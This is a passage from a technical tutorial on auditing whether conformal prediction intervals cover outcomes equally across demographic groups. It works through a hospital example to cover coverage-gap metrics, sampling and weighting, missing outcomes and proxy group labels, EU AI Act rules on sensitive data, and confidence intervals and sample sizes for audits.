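A group's coverage is the weighted average of its parts' coverages, so at least one part has coverage no higher than the whole group's. Splitting a group therefore never raises worst-group coverage, and for similar reasons it never reduces the max–min gap or WCovGap. WCovGap rises only if one part is above the nominal level and the other is below it. If C were split into a group of 250 with 90% coverage and a group of 200 with 83.5%, worst-group coverage would drop to 83.5% but WCovGap would not change.

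The split of B shows that 89% coverage can conceal a badly covered half. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Tilted Mondrian* that calibrating separately by sex can likewise leave large differences within occupations. A simulation by Braun and colleagues shows that poorly chosen groups can hide a problem almost completely. They compared intervals whose coverage was off by 9.8 points for the average person with intervals that had exactly 90% coverage for everyone. They clustered people on eight features, only one of which affected how much outcomes varied, so most clusters mixed well-covered and badly covered people. CovGap was 1.6 points for the bad intervals and 1.4 for the perfect ones. Other methods search for badly covered people without using named groups.

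### When the metrics disagree about which model is better

Suppose the hospital tests a new model on the same 4,000 patients. It covers 3,595 of them, as many as the current model, but the covered patients are distributed differently across the groups.

| | Current model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Group A covered | 2,184 (91.0%) | 2,172 (90.5%) |
| Group B covered | 890 (89.0%) | 895 (89.5%) |
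| Group C covered | 392 (87.1%) | 402 (89.3%) |
| Group D covered | 129 (86.0%) | 126 (84.0%) |
| WCovGap | 1.3 points | 0.7 points |
| CovGap | 2.2 points | 1.9 points |
| Worst-group coverage | 86% | 84% |
| Max–min gap | 5.0 points | 6.5 points |
| Standard deviation | 2.2 points | 2.9 points |

The new model is better on both average deviations and worse on the other three metrics. Its intervals cover 15 more patients in B and C, where coverage is now close to 90%, but 12 fewer in A, which was over-covered, and 3 fewer in D, which was already the worst-covered group. The new model scores better even on CovGap, which gives D the same weight as A, because the improvement in C is larger than the loss in D.

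The new model is the better choice if the priority is to bring coverage near 90% for as many patients as possible, but the current one is better if no group's coverage should get worse to improve coverage for others. Calculation can't settle which priority is right, so the audit plan should state the main metric.

### Ratios of coverage and ratios of miss rates

Some auditors divide one group's result by another's instead of subtracting. Lum and colleagues list the ratio of the largest group value to the smallest as a common summary metric, and Microsoft's fairness software Fairlearn uses it. For coverage, this ratio can make a serious difference look trivial. Group A's coverage of 91% is only 1.06 times group D's 86%, but the intervals miss 9% of patients in A and 14% in D, so misses are 1.56 times as common in D.

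The gap between the two ratios grows as the nominal level rises. If coverage were 99% in one group and 94% in another, the ratio of coverages would be only 1.05, but the second group's miss rate would be six times the first's. The difference in coverage is 5 points in both examples. Ratios of miss rates are therefore more informative than ratios of coverages when intervals are meant to miss rarely.

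Ratios of miss rates can also make small differences look large. Miss rates of 0.1% and 0.3% have a ratio of three, although they differ by only 2 patients in 1,000. The ratio is undefined if one group has no misses. An auditor who reports a ratio should give both miss rates beside it. Comparing a group's miss rate with the nominal rate is also often useful. For example, patients in D have 1.4 times as many misses as a 90% interval should produce.

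### Which metric to use

Marginal coverage and the max–min gap work well together for screening many predictors or hospitals. Marginal coverage lies between the lowest and highest group coverages, so no group's coverage can differ from it by more than the gap. With marginal coverage of 89.9% and a gap of 5.0 points, no named group can have coverage below 84.9%. If 84.9% is within the tolerance, the auditor can move on to the next predictor or hospital.

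An average deviation compares models using every group's result. WCovGap is safer when studies divide people differently, because splitting a group with uniform coverage does not change WCovGap. CovGap is better when the groups are fixed and each should count equally, provided the auditor separates under-coverage from over-coverage. Either average should appear beside worst-group coverage, because both averages can improve while one group becomes worse off, as group D does under the hospital's new model.

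If the purpose is to protect the worst-off group, worst-group coverage should be the main metric. The auditor should name the group and state its size, because 86% coverage among 150 patients is much weaker evidence than 86% among 15,000.

The audit should always include a table of the groups, with the number of people and the number covered in each. Readers can calculate every metric above from those counts. The table also shows whether the auditor left anyone out. Without group D, the hospital's worst-group coverage would rise to 87.1% and its max–min gap would shrink to 3.9 points. Lum and colleagues warn that leaving out small groups can further marginalise their members.

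## Collecting audit data that represent each group

Summary metrics are calculated from each group's coverage, which an auditor has to estimate from an audit set. A flawed audit set can create a coverage gap, hide one or reverse its direction. In *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023) advise auditors to define the target population first. This is usually everyone who will be subject to the model's predictions. For the hospital, it is the future patients whose beds the nurses will plan using the intervals. If the auditor can sample only two of the ten wards, the results describe just those two.

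### Keeping audit data separate from training and calibration data

With 500 calibration patients, the hospital's threshold is the 451st smallest error. If no errors are tied, the intervals contain the true stay for exactly 451 of those patients. An auditor who reused these patients for the audit would therefore measure marginal coverage of 90.2%, whatever the coverage among new patients.

If an auditor reuses the calibration data after group-wise calibration, the calibration procedure predetermines the measured coverage in every group. With 100 calibration patients in each group, measured coverage is 91% everywhere and the between-group gap is zero, even if true coverage is 87% in one group and 93% in another. After pooled calibration, reusing the data predetermines only the overall measured coverage. Differences between groups remain visible, but the auditor cannot tell whether coverage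 is too low for everybody.

Reusing training data biases the audit in a different way. A model usually makes smaller errors on the patients it was trained on, so its intervals cover their outcomes more often. Suppose the hospital's intervals cover 98% of training patients and 88% of new ones, in both group A and group D. If 40% of the auditor's A patients come from the training data and none of the D patients do, measured coverage in A is 0.4 × 98% + 0.6 × 88% = 92%. Coverage in D is 88%, so the audit shows a 4-percentage-point gap that does not exist among new patients.

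Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*. A model has memorised the 90% of a population that was in its training data and fails on everyone else. Its prediction sets can reach 90% coverage by covering everyone in the training data and none of the remaining 10%.

Hospitals readmit patients, so the auditor should keep all of a patient's admissions in the same set, whether training, calibration or audit. The vendor should not use the audit set to choose between models. If it tries 20 versions on that set and submits the one with the smallest coverage gap between groups, the gap will be small partly by chance.

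### Oversampling small groups

A simple random sample of 4,000 patients contains only about 150 from group D. The auditor could instead draw 1,000 patients at random from each group, a design called stratified random sampling. Each group's coverage estimate remains unbiased, because every member of the group still has the same chance of selection. Averages over all patients do change, so the auditor has to weight each group by its share of the population when computing them.

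If the four coverages are the same as in the original audit, the results are:

| | 1,000 per group, unweighted | Weighted by population share |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal coverage | 88.3% | 89.9% |
| WCovGap | 2.2 points | 1.3 points |

Without the weights, the auditor would wrongly conclude that the intervals' overall coverage is 1.7 points below 90%. Worst-group coverage, the max–min gap, CovGap and the standard deviation need no correction because their formulas don't use group sizes.

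Singh and colleagues show that the most efficient way to compare two groups is to sample each in proportion to the standard deviation of the measure within it. For coverage c, the standard deviation is √(c(1 − c)), which is 0.286 in group A and 0.347 in group D. About 55% of the sample should therefore come from D, but sampling equal numbers would require only 1% more people for the same precision.

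The auditor must sample randomly within each group. If the extra D patients come from a clinic for complicated cases, the audit will probably underestimate D's coverage.

### Survey weights and clustered records

People in the same group often have different chances of entering the sample. Survey organisations account for this with weights, where a person's weight w is roughly the number of people in the population they represent. *Predicting Current Outcomes From Historical Survey Data With Weighted Conformal Prediction* (Lee, Jung and Hong, 2026) describes the sampling in NHANES, a large American health survey. NHANES selects counties, then clusters of census blocks, then homes and finally people, and gives members of minority groups a higher chance of selection. The design aims for about equal chances within each demographic group, but some people do not respond.

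Weighted group coverage is

c_w(g) = Σ wZ / Σ w,

where both sums run over the members of group g in the audit set. Suppose that 100 of the 150 patients in group D come from a city site and have a weight of 1, while 50 come from rural sites and have a weight of 4. The intervals cover 90 of the city patients and 39 of the rural ones. Unweighted coverage is 129/150, or 86%. Weighted coverage is (90 + 4 × 39)/(100 + 4 × 50) = 246/300, or 82%, because rural patients are two thirds of the group but only a third of the sample.

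If every member of a group has the same weight, that weight cancels out of this formula, so only differences in weight within a group matter. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, weighting raised the average max–min gap from 11.5 to 13.5 points. Unequal weights within the groups must have caused this increase, part of which may be extra noise. The paper attributes the increase to the weights counting under-represented groups more heavily, but that alone cannot change any group's coverage.

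Unequal weights add noise because a few people count for a lot. If everyone's coverage indicator has variance v, independently of the weights and of other people's indicators, the variance of weighted coverage is v · Σw²/(Σw)². An unweighted sample of n people would have variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

For group D this is 300²/(100 × 1² + 50 × 4²) = 90,000/900 = 100, so the 150 patients are about as informative as 100 patients with equal weights.

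An auditor should accept this loss of precision when the weights are related to the model's errors. Such weights also matter for calibration. In simulations in *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023), ignoring highly informative weights led to extreme over-coverage.

Clustering also reduces the information in a sample. Two admissions of the same patient, or two patients on the same ward, tend to resemble each other, so the second adds less than a fresh patient would. If every cluster has m records and ρ is the correlation between the coverage indicators of two records in the same cluster, the variance of measured coverage grows by the design effect:

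1 + (m − 1)ρ

If group D's 150 records are three admissions each from 50 patients and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 2 and the effective sample size is 75. A much weaker correlation can reduce the effective sample size further when clusters are large. If the records come from 5 wards with 30 patients each and ρ is only 0.05, the design effect is 2.45 and the effective sample size is 61. When a sample has both unequal weights and clusters, dividing its size by both design effects gives a rough estimate of the effective sample size. For group D, with 1.5 for the weights and 2.45 for the clusters, that is 150/(1.5 × 2.45), or about 41.

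When some people have repeated records, a group's coverage also depends on whether it is averaged over records or over people. Suppose a group has 90 patients with one admission each and 10 patients with nine each. The intervals cover 95% of admissions for the patients admitted once and 75% for those admitted nine times. Coverage is then 85% per admission but 93% when averaged over patients. A nurse planning beds needs the figure per admission, while patient advocates concerned with fair treatment may prefer the average over patients.

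### Outcomes that nobody observed

A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose that it builds a prediction set for 1,000 applicants from one group, approves 800 and later finds that the sets contained the true outcome for 720 of them. Observed coverage is 90%, but nobody knows what the other 200 would have done. If the sets missed all 200, coverage among applicants would be 720/1,000, or 72%. If they covered all 200, it would be 920/1,000, or 92%. In general, when the auditor observes outcomes for a share r of a group and coverage among those people is c_obs,

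r · c_obs ≤ c(g) ≤ r · c_obs + (1 − r).

The width of this range equals the share of missing outcomes, and a larger sample does not shrink it. The coverage gap between two groups is even more uncertain. If a second group also has observed coverage of 90% but only 5% of its outcomes are missing, its true coverage is between 85.5% and 90.5%. Its coverage could then be anywhere from 6.5 points below the first group's to 18.5 points above it, even though the observed gap is zero.

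The prediction sets can narrow the range. A set with both "repays" and "defaults" always contains the true outcome, so the auditor knows that Z = 1 without seeing it. If 100 of the 200 rejected applicants have such sets, the lower bound rises from 72% to 82%. If a patient is still in hospital after the upper end of their interval, the auditor already knows that the interval missed. Excluding patients who have not gone home would remove many long stays and make coverage look too high, especially in groups where long stays are common.

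Auditors often assume instead that people with missing outcomes are covered as often as similar people whose outcomes are known. This assumption gives a single estimate, but it fails if loan officers reject people for reasons that the data don't include and that are related to how predictable those people's outcomes are.

Collecting some of the missing outcomes is more reliable. If the lender approved a random 50 of the 200 rejected applicants and the sets covered 35 of them, estimated coverage in the rejected group would be 70%. Coverage among all applicants would then be about 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%. The 70% estimate is imprecise, but it has only a fifth of the weight in the overall figure.

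None of this is necessary if the lender uses the sets only for approved borrowers, for example to set aside money for losses, because those borrowers are then the target population.

A "Not sure" answer can be a less obvious form of missing survey data. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* excluded the 757 people who gave this answer, 14% of the combined sample, from its main analysis. These people may have no underlying answer on the five-point scale, so the paper also tested the effect of coding their answers as the midpoint.

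### Missing or guessed group membership

Suppose the hospital's audit also included 30 patients with no recorded group, of whom the intervals covered 24 and missed 6. Any of them could belong to group D. If D includes all 6 missed patients and none of the covered ones, its coverage is 129/156, or 82.7%. If D includes all 24 covered patients and none of the missed ones, its coverage is 153/174, or 87.9%. Reporting both figures is better than silently dropping the 30 patients.

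Sometimes nobody has recorded group membership, and auditors may guess it from a proxy. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) notes that American health plans lack race and ethnicity data for most members, because collecting it is expensive and people fear discrimination. A well-known American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines surname and address with census data to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each racial group. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, used it in a case that led to a $98 million settlement with the car lender Ally Bank.

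If the wrong guesses have nothing to do with coverage, they make the gap look smaller. Suppose that true coverage is 92% in group 1 and 82% in group 2. Of the people the auditor assigns to group 1, 5% really belong to group 2, and 30% of those assigned to group 2 really belong to group 1. Measured coverages are

- 0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 82% = 91.5% for group 1,
- 0.70 × 82% + 0.30 × 92% = 85% for group 2.

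The measured gap shrinks from 10 points to 6.5. In general, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by 1 − e₁ − e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are the shares of wrong guesses in the two inferred groups. An auditor who knows those shares can divide the measured gap by this factor to recover the true one, as long as the errors are independent of coverage.

Inferring people's group from where they live can exaggerate the gap between groups. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. One racial group makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and 30% of the poor one, and a second group makes up the rest of each. The true gap in approval rates is 40 points. An auditor who assigns all residents to their neighbourhood's majority group would measure a gap of 100 points, because the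 errors move approved people out of the disadvantaged group and rejected people into it.

The same thing can happen with coverage. Suppose two areas, north and south, have 1,000 patients each. Group 1 makes up 70% of patients in the north and 30% in the south, and everyone else is in group 2. In one scenario, intervals cover 95% of patients in the north and 80% in the south, regardless of group. In the other, they cover 95% of group 1 and 80% of group 2, regardless of area. An auditor can assign every patient to the majority group in their area, or count each patient partly in both groups, in proportion to each group's share of the area's patients.

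| | Coverage depends only on area | Coverage depends only on group |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 6.0 points | 15.0 points |
| Gap when everyone joins the local majority | 15.0 points | 6.0 points |
| Gap when patients count by probability | 6.0 points | 2.4 points |

Counting by probability works if, among people with the same proxy value, coverage does not depend on the group. Chen and colleagues prove this and show that otherwise the method can overstate or understate the gap between groups. They also tested both approaches on about 17 million American mortgage applications, using the racial mix of each applicant's census tract as the proxy and self-reported race as the truth. Assigning people to their most probable group exaggerated the gaps in approval rates, while counting by probability understated them. Assigning only people whose group seemed nearly certain did not help, since a minimum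 probability of 0.9 left 63% of applicants unclassified and tended to exaggerate the gaps more than lower minimums did.

Kallus and colleagues prove that, without strong assumptions, even unlimited data cannot determine the gap unless the proxy perfectly predicts either group membership or the result being compared. They derive the range of gaps that the data allow, and their formula works for coverage if Z replaces the lender's decision. Suppose the auditor knows the racial mix of the two areas and finds coverage of 90.5% in the north and 84.5% in the south. The intervals missed 95 patients in the north and 155 in the south, 250 in all. Each group has 1,000 members, with enough in each area to account for every miss there. Either group's coverage could therefore be anywhere from 75% to 100%, and the gap could be as large as 25 points in either direction.

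A better proxy narrows the range. If group 1 made up 95% of the north and 5% of the south, then with the same coverages, group 1's coverage could be anywhere from 4 points below group 2's to 16 points above it. Kallus and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. Location and income, as proxies for race, gave wide ranges for mortgage decisions, but genetic data gave narrow ones for doses of the blood thinner warfarin. When the range includes zero, the auditor should not report a gap. A small sample with self-reported group membership may be more useful than a large one with guessed membership.

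### Errors in recorded outcomes and changes over time

An audit measures coverage by checking whether each prediction set contains the recorded outcome, which may be wrong. Suppose the skin app's true coverage is 90% for both people with light skin and people with dark skin, but the recorded diagnosis is wrong for 2% of people with light skin and 10% of people with dark skin. Suppose also that a wrong diagnosis falls inside the set 40% of the time, and that errors in the records are unrelated to whether the set contains the true condition. Measured coverage is then 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 40% = 89% for light skin and 0.90 × 90% + 0.10 × 40% = 85% for dark skin. The audit would show a 4-point gap caused entirely by errors in the records.

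Errors can also raise measured coverage. A doctor who sees the app's list before making a diagnosis may wrongly choose a condition from it, which makes the list appear right. The auditor can check for both problems by having specialists who have not seen the lists re-examine a random sample of cases from each group.

Singh and colleagues warn that an audit may define the outcome differently from the model or its users. If the model predicts when a patient will be medically fit to leave but the audit records the day of departure, coverage will look too low for patients who wait for a place in a care home. Most of those patients are probably old, so the mismatch would look like a coverage gap between age groups.

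Even an audit without errors measures past coverage, which can change as the makeup of a group changes. In the hospital's older group, overall coverage of 84% could consist of 86% among patients aged 75 to 84 and 76% among those aged 85 and over, if patients aged 85 and over make up a fifth of the group. If their share doubles to two fifths, the group's coverage falls to 82%, although the model, the threshold and the patients' behaviour have not changed. The auditor can correct for this by weighting each age band's coverage by the band's current share of the group.

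Correcting only for the sizes of broad groups may not be enough. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, intervals that adjusted for changes in group sizes could substantially over-cover or under-cover when other features also changed. Reweighting doesn't help if similar patients start to have different outcomes than before, for example because the hospital begins to send people home earlier. Zhou and colleagues mention fraud, where criminals keep changing tactics to avoid detection. Their method uses a small set of recent cases with known outcomes to learn where an old model now fails. An auditor also needs recent cases, and should state the dates that the audit set covers. Recent cases are hardest to get when outcomes are slow, as with loan repayment, because the newest complete records may concern people who applied years ago.

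### Whether auditors may hold data on protected groups

The law sometimes prevents auditors from getting the group labels they need. Chen and colleagues reported in 2018 that under American rules, credit card and car loan companies could not require applicants to state their race, although they could ask them to volunteer it for compliance checks. Mortgage lenders could collect the information.

European Union law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data. *Article 4a* of the EU's AI Act, as annotated on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines these as data about a person's race or ethnicity, political views, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, genes, health, sex life or sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone. Sex and age are not on the list, but a hospital audit by age still uses special-category data because lengths of stay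 and diagnoses are health data.

Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally let providers of high-risk AI systems process such data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, replaced that paragraph with Article 4a, which also applies to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, defines a provider as one that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. It defines a deployer as one that uses a system under its own authority. A hospital that buys a model is therefore a deployer and can now rely on Article 4a to check the model's coverage by ethnicity.

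The processing must be strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and providers and deployers must meet all of these conditions as well as ordinary data protection law:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and state-of-the-art measures such as pseudonymisation protect privacy.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
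- No other parties receive or access the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

Research on proxies can help an organisation meet the first and last conditions, because it shows why surnames and addresses may not reveal even the direction of a gap.

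Article 4a already applies. The Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, which include checking data for bias, apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems connected with regulated products. Article 4a permits deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, to test for bias but does not require them to.

The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) objected to the proposal for this reason. It argued that the EU was making sensitive data easier to process instead of placing stronger duties on developers and users, and that this endangered people who already face discrimination. The EU's data protection authorities viewed the proposal more favourably in January 2026, but the National Law Review reports that they wanted processing to remain strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards. The final text keeps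 the strict-necessity test for everyone it covers.

Article 4a gives no permission to an outside auditor, who neither provides nor deploys the system, and it bars other parties from accessing the data. It is unclear whether this bar applies to a contractor who works under the hospital's instructions. It is safer for the auditor to write the analysis code and for the hospital to run it, then share only the number of patients and the number covered in each group. The hospital should first combine very small groups, because a row with two patients and no one covered reveals the result for both. If the hospital keeps the table of counts, it can also compare later audits with this one after deleting the individual records.

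## Confidence intervals and sample sizes for one group and for two

The hospital's intervals covered 129 of the 150 patients in group D, or 86%. Coverage might have been 83% or 89% in another 150 patients from the same group, so 86% is only an estimate of D's true coverage. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true coverage. Its width depends mainly on how many group members are in the audit set, so an auditor can work out in advance how many people a useful audit needs.

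### How far measured coverage strays from true coverage

Suppose the auditor keeps the predictor fixed and draws n people independently from a group whose true coverage is c. Each person's coverage indicator Z is 1 with probability c and 0 otherwise, so the number of covered people has a binomial distribution with parameters n and c.

Because Z is always 0 or 1, Z² equals Z. The average of Z² is therefore c, and the variance of Z is c − c², or c(1 − c). The variances of independent people add up, so the number covered has variance nc(1 − c). Measured coverage, written ĉ, is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n². Its standard error, the typical distance between measured and true coverage, is the square root of the result:

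SE = √(c(1 − c)/n)

The auditor doesn't know c and usually uses ĉ instead. For group D, this gives a standard error of √(0.86 × 0.14/150), or 2.8 percentage points. For group A, with 2,400 patients, it gives 0.6 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many people.

If the sample has unequal weights or repeated records, the effective sample size should replace n. With the effective size of 41 calculated earlier for a weighted and clustered sample from D, the standard error would be 5.4 points.

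### Confidence intervals for one group

The textbook 95% confidence interval, called the normal or Wald interval, is ĉ ± 1.96 × SE. It approximates the binomial distribution with a normal distribution. For D it runs from 80.4% to 91.6%. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of samples, but the Wald interval often contains it in fewer when coverage is near 90% or 95%.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the normal interval contains the true coverage. In a group of 100 people, it does so 95.2% of the time if the true coverage is 89.4%, but only 91.1% of the time if it is 89.3%. The rate jumps because the number of covered people is a whole number, so a tiny change in the true coverage can push one common count outside the range of counts whose intervals contain it. A popular textbook rule allows the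 normal interval when the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least 5, or at least 10 in a stricter version. The group with 89.3% coverage passes even the stricter version, with 10.7 expected misses.

Small groups with high coverage have a worse problem. If true coverage is 95%, a sample of 30 people has a 21% chance of containing no misses. Measured coverage ĉ is then 100%, the estimated standard error is zero, and the interval shrinks to the single value 100%. More generally, when a sample has too few misses, ĉ is too high and the estimated standard error is too small.

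The Wilson interval avoids this by using the standard error that each candidate value would imply. It contains every c for which

|ĉ − c| ≤ 1.96 × √(c(1 − c)/n).

To check whether D's interval contains 90%, the auditor calculates the standard error at 90%, which is 2.45 points. Measured coverage is 4 points away, or 1.63 standard errors, so 90% is in the interval. Solving the inequality for c gives both limits at once. With z = 1.96, they are

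(nĉ + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± (z√n/(n + z²)) × √(ĉ(1 − ĉ) + z²/(4n)).

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit is the coverage at which a result at least as high as the observed one would have a probability of 2.5%. Its upper limit is the coverage at which a result at least as low as the observed one would have that probability. The interval contains the true coverage in at least 95% of samples, whatever the true coverage is, but it is often wider than necessary.

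| Group | Measured coverage | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (2,400 patients) | 91.0% | 89.9–92.1% | 89.8–92.1% | 89.8–92.1% |
| B (1,000) | 89.0% | 87.1–90.9% | 86.9–90.8% | 86.9–90.9% |
| C (450) | 87.1% | 84.0–90.2% | 83.7–89.9% | 83.7–90.1% |
| D (150) | 86.0% | 80.4–91.6% | 79.5–90.7% | 79.4–91.1% |

Group D has the lowest measured coverage, but its Wilson interval includes 90%. Its true coverage could be the 90% the hospital asked for, or the prediction intervals could miss one in five of its patients. Only group C's Wilson interval lies entirely below 90%, and only just.

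The result for C depends on the method, because its normal and Clopper–Pearson intervals both extend slightly past 90%. The audit plan should therefore name one method in advance. Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval for small samples and call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative" unless the auditor needs a strict guarantee. For more than 40 people, they prefer a simpler method with similar results, which adds two imaginary covered people and two imaginary missed ones, then applies the normal formula. For D, this gives 79.4% to 90.7%. *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025) compared the methods for samples of up to 1,000 and found that adding four imaginary people worked best at the 95% level.

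The normal interval remains common partly because SAS statistical software still prints it by default. The online guide *Confidence intervals for Proportions* reports a consensus among statisticians against using it. The guide also advises against the old practice of switching methods according to the sample size or the number of misses, since modern methods work across the whole range of both.

### Confidence intervals for the gap between two groups

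When two groups' samples are independent, the variances of their measured coverages add. The standard error of the gap is

√(ĉ₁(1 − ĉ₁)/n₁ + ĉ₂(1 − ĉ₂)/n₂),

and the normal interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap. For A and D the standard error is 2.9 points, almost all of it from D. Auditing another 10,000 patients from A would hardly narrow the interval.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011), in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, found that this interval usually contains the true difference too rarely until each group has about 100 people, and that unequal group sizes make it worse. They recommend several alternatives, including Newcombe's, which combines the two groups' Wilson intervals. If these run from l₁ to u₁ and from l₂ to u₂, the limits for the gap are

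- lower: (ĉ₁ − ĉ₂) − √((ĉ₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − ĉ₂)²)
- upper: (ĉ₁ − ĉ₂) + √((u₁ − ĉ₁)² + (ĉ₂ − l₂)²)

The gap is smallest when the first group's coverage is lower than measured and the second's is higher, so the lower limit uses l₁ and u₂. Fagerland and colleagues found that the method works acceptably with at least 40 people in each group, even when both proportions are near 100%.

| Comparison | Measured gap | Normal interval | Newcombe interval |
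|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 2.0 points | −0.3 to 4.3 | −0.2 to 4.4 |
| A minus C | 3.9 points | 0.6 to 7.2 | 0.9 to 7.5 |
| A minus D | 5.0 points | −0.7 to 10.7 | 0.2 to 11.5 |

The A–D gap is the largest measured, but the evidence for the A–C gap is stronger. The A–C gap is 2.3 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.02. If A and C had equal true coverage, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear in about 2% of audits. The A–D gap is 1.7 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of 0.08.

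Newcombe's interval for A and D barely excludes zero. D's Wilson interval extends 6.5 points below its measured coverage but only 4.7 points above it, because measured coverage varies less by chance when true coverage is higher. The normal interval ignores this asymmetry and allows for implausibly high coverage in D. The standard two-proportion test, which estimates the standard error as if both groups had the same coverage, also gives a p-value of 0.04 for A and D. Because the result is so close to the threshold, the auditor should report the interval and not just whether it excludes zero.

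Checking whether the two groups' own intervals overlap can miss a gap that an interval for the gap itself would detect. The Wilson intervals of A and C overlap slightly, between 89.8% and 89.9%, yet both intervals for the gap exclude zero. The overlap check is too strict because it requires a gap large enough to remain even if both groups' estimates were off by their full margins of error in opposite directions.

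*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score called significant excess, which is the distance from zero to the nearest end of the gap's confidence interval, or zero if the interval contains zero. With Newcombe's method, the score is 0.9 points for A–C, 0.2 for A–D and zero for A–B. The score ranks gaps by how much of them chance cannot explain. It is not enough on its own for an audit, because a group with very few members will usually score zero however badly the prediction intervals cover it. This means a vendor could improve its score by collecting less data.

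### How many people an audit needs

The power of an audit is the probability that it detects a true gap of a given size. Auditors usually aim for 80% power with a two-sided 5% test, which detects a gap if the measured value is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen in 80% of audits, the true gap must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, because 80% of a bell curve lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. With n people in each group, setting the gap equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

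n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [c₁(1 − c₁) + c₂(1 − c₂)] / (c₁ − c₂)².

| True coverages | People needed |
|---|---|
| 90% and 85% | about 680 per group |
| 90% and 88% | about 3,800 per group |
| 95% and 90% | about 430 per group |
| 90% and 85%, with the 90% group very large | about 400 in the smaller group |

The gap is squared in the denominator of the sample-size formula, so detecting a 2-point gap takes between five and six times as many people as detecting a 5-point gap. A gap of the same size is easier to detect at higher coverage, because measured coverage varies less there. If one group is very large, its sampling error is almost zero and the smaller group needs fewer people. Comparing one group with the fixed nominal level of 90%, using Wilson's interval, takes fewer still, and about 320 people are enough to detect a shortfall when true coverage is 85%.

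Singh and colleagues give a version of the formula for groups of unequal size. If a share p₁ of the sample comes from group 1, the total number of people needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [c₁(1 − c₁)/p₁ + c₂(1 − c₂)/(1 − p₁)] / (gap − tolerance)².

Suppose the group with 85% coverage makes up 5% of patients and everyone else has 90% coverage. With no tolerance, detecting the difference requires a simple random sample of about 8,300 people, 415 of them from the small group. Sampling equal numbers from both groups would require about 1,370 people in total.

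The required sample size depends heavily on the tolerance. If the auditor must show that a true 5-point gap exceeds a 2-point tolerance, only 3 points remain to be detected, and the requirement rises from 680 to about 1,900 per group. To compare several groups, Singh and colleagues suggest measuring each against one reference group, such as the privileged one. An auditor who makes many comparisons also needs a stricter significance level than the 5% assumed here.

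The formula requires a guess at each group's coverage, which can come from an earlier audit or a small pilot study. Singh and colleagues warn that using pilot results to size the main study can bias the estimated gap, and say that combining the estimates from both studies avoids this bias. They also advise treating the calculated sample size as approximate.

Often the auditor cannot choose the sample size because the data already exist. The formula then works in reverse and gives the minimum detectable gap, the smallest true gap that the audit would detect with 80% probability. If A's true coverage is 90%, the figures for the hospital are:

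| Group compared with A | Patients | Minimum detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1,000 | 3.5 points |
| C | 450 | 5.0 points |
| D | 150 | 9.2 points |

If D's true coverage were 85%, the audit would have only a 39% chance of detecting the 5-point gap. With 150 patients in D, the measured gap has to be nearly 6 points before the normal interval excludes zero, so the audit can detect a true 5-point gap only when chance makes it look larger than it is.

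### The smallest group that can give a verdict

If a group is very small, a test may be unable to show a difference whatever the result. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated the minimum group size for decisions such as loan approvals. If a model rejects 90% of the population and every member of a group, the group needs at least 35 members before their test can show that the model treats it worse than others. In a smaller group, rejection of every member could be due to chance.

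If 90% of the population is covered, an audit needs roughly 35 people from a group, with no misses, to show that the group's coverage is higher. An audit can detect under-coverage in smaller groups, but only when it is extreme. With 10 people, the Clopper–Pearson interval lies entirely below 90% only if there are at least 4 misses, and with 30 people only if there are at least 8. If a group's true miss rate is 20%, twice the intended rate, a sample of 30 would have 8 or more misses in only 24% of audits.

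Groups of this size are common once an audit divides people finely. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) built a benchmark of invented patients for testing audits of medical risk models, with 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases. They divided the held-out patients by 15 attributes, such as race, income and housing, and by three combinations of attributes. The median group had 308 patients, 54 of the 78 groups had fewer than 500, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30. In a coverage audit that compared each group with a very large group with 90% coverage, the minimum detectable gap would be about 6 points for a group of 308 and about 24 points for a group of 30.

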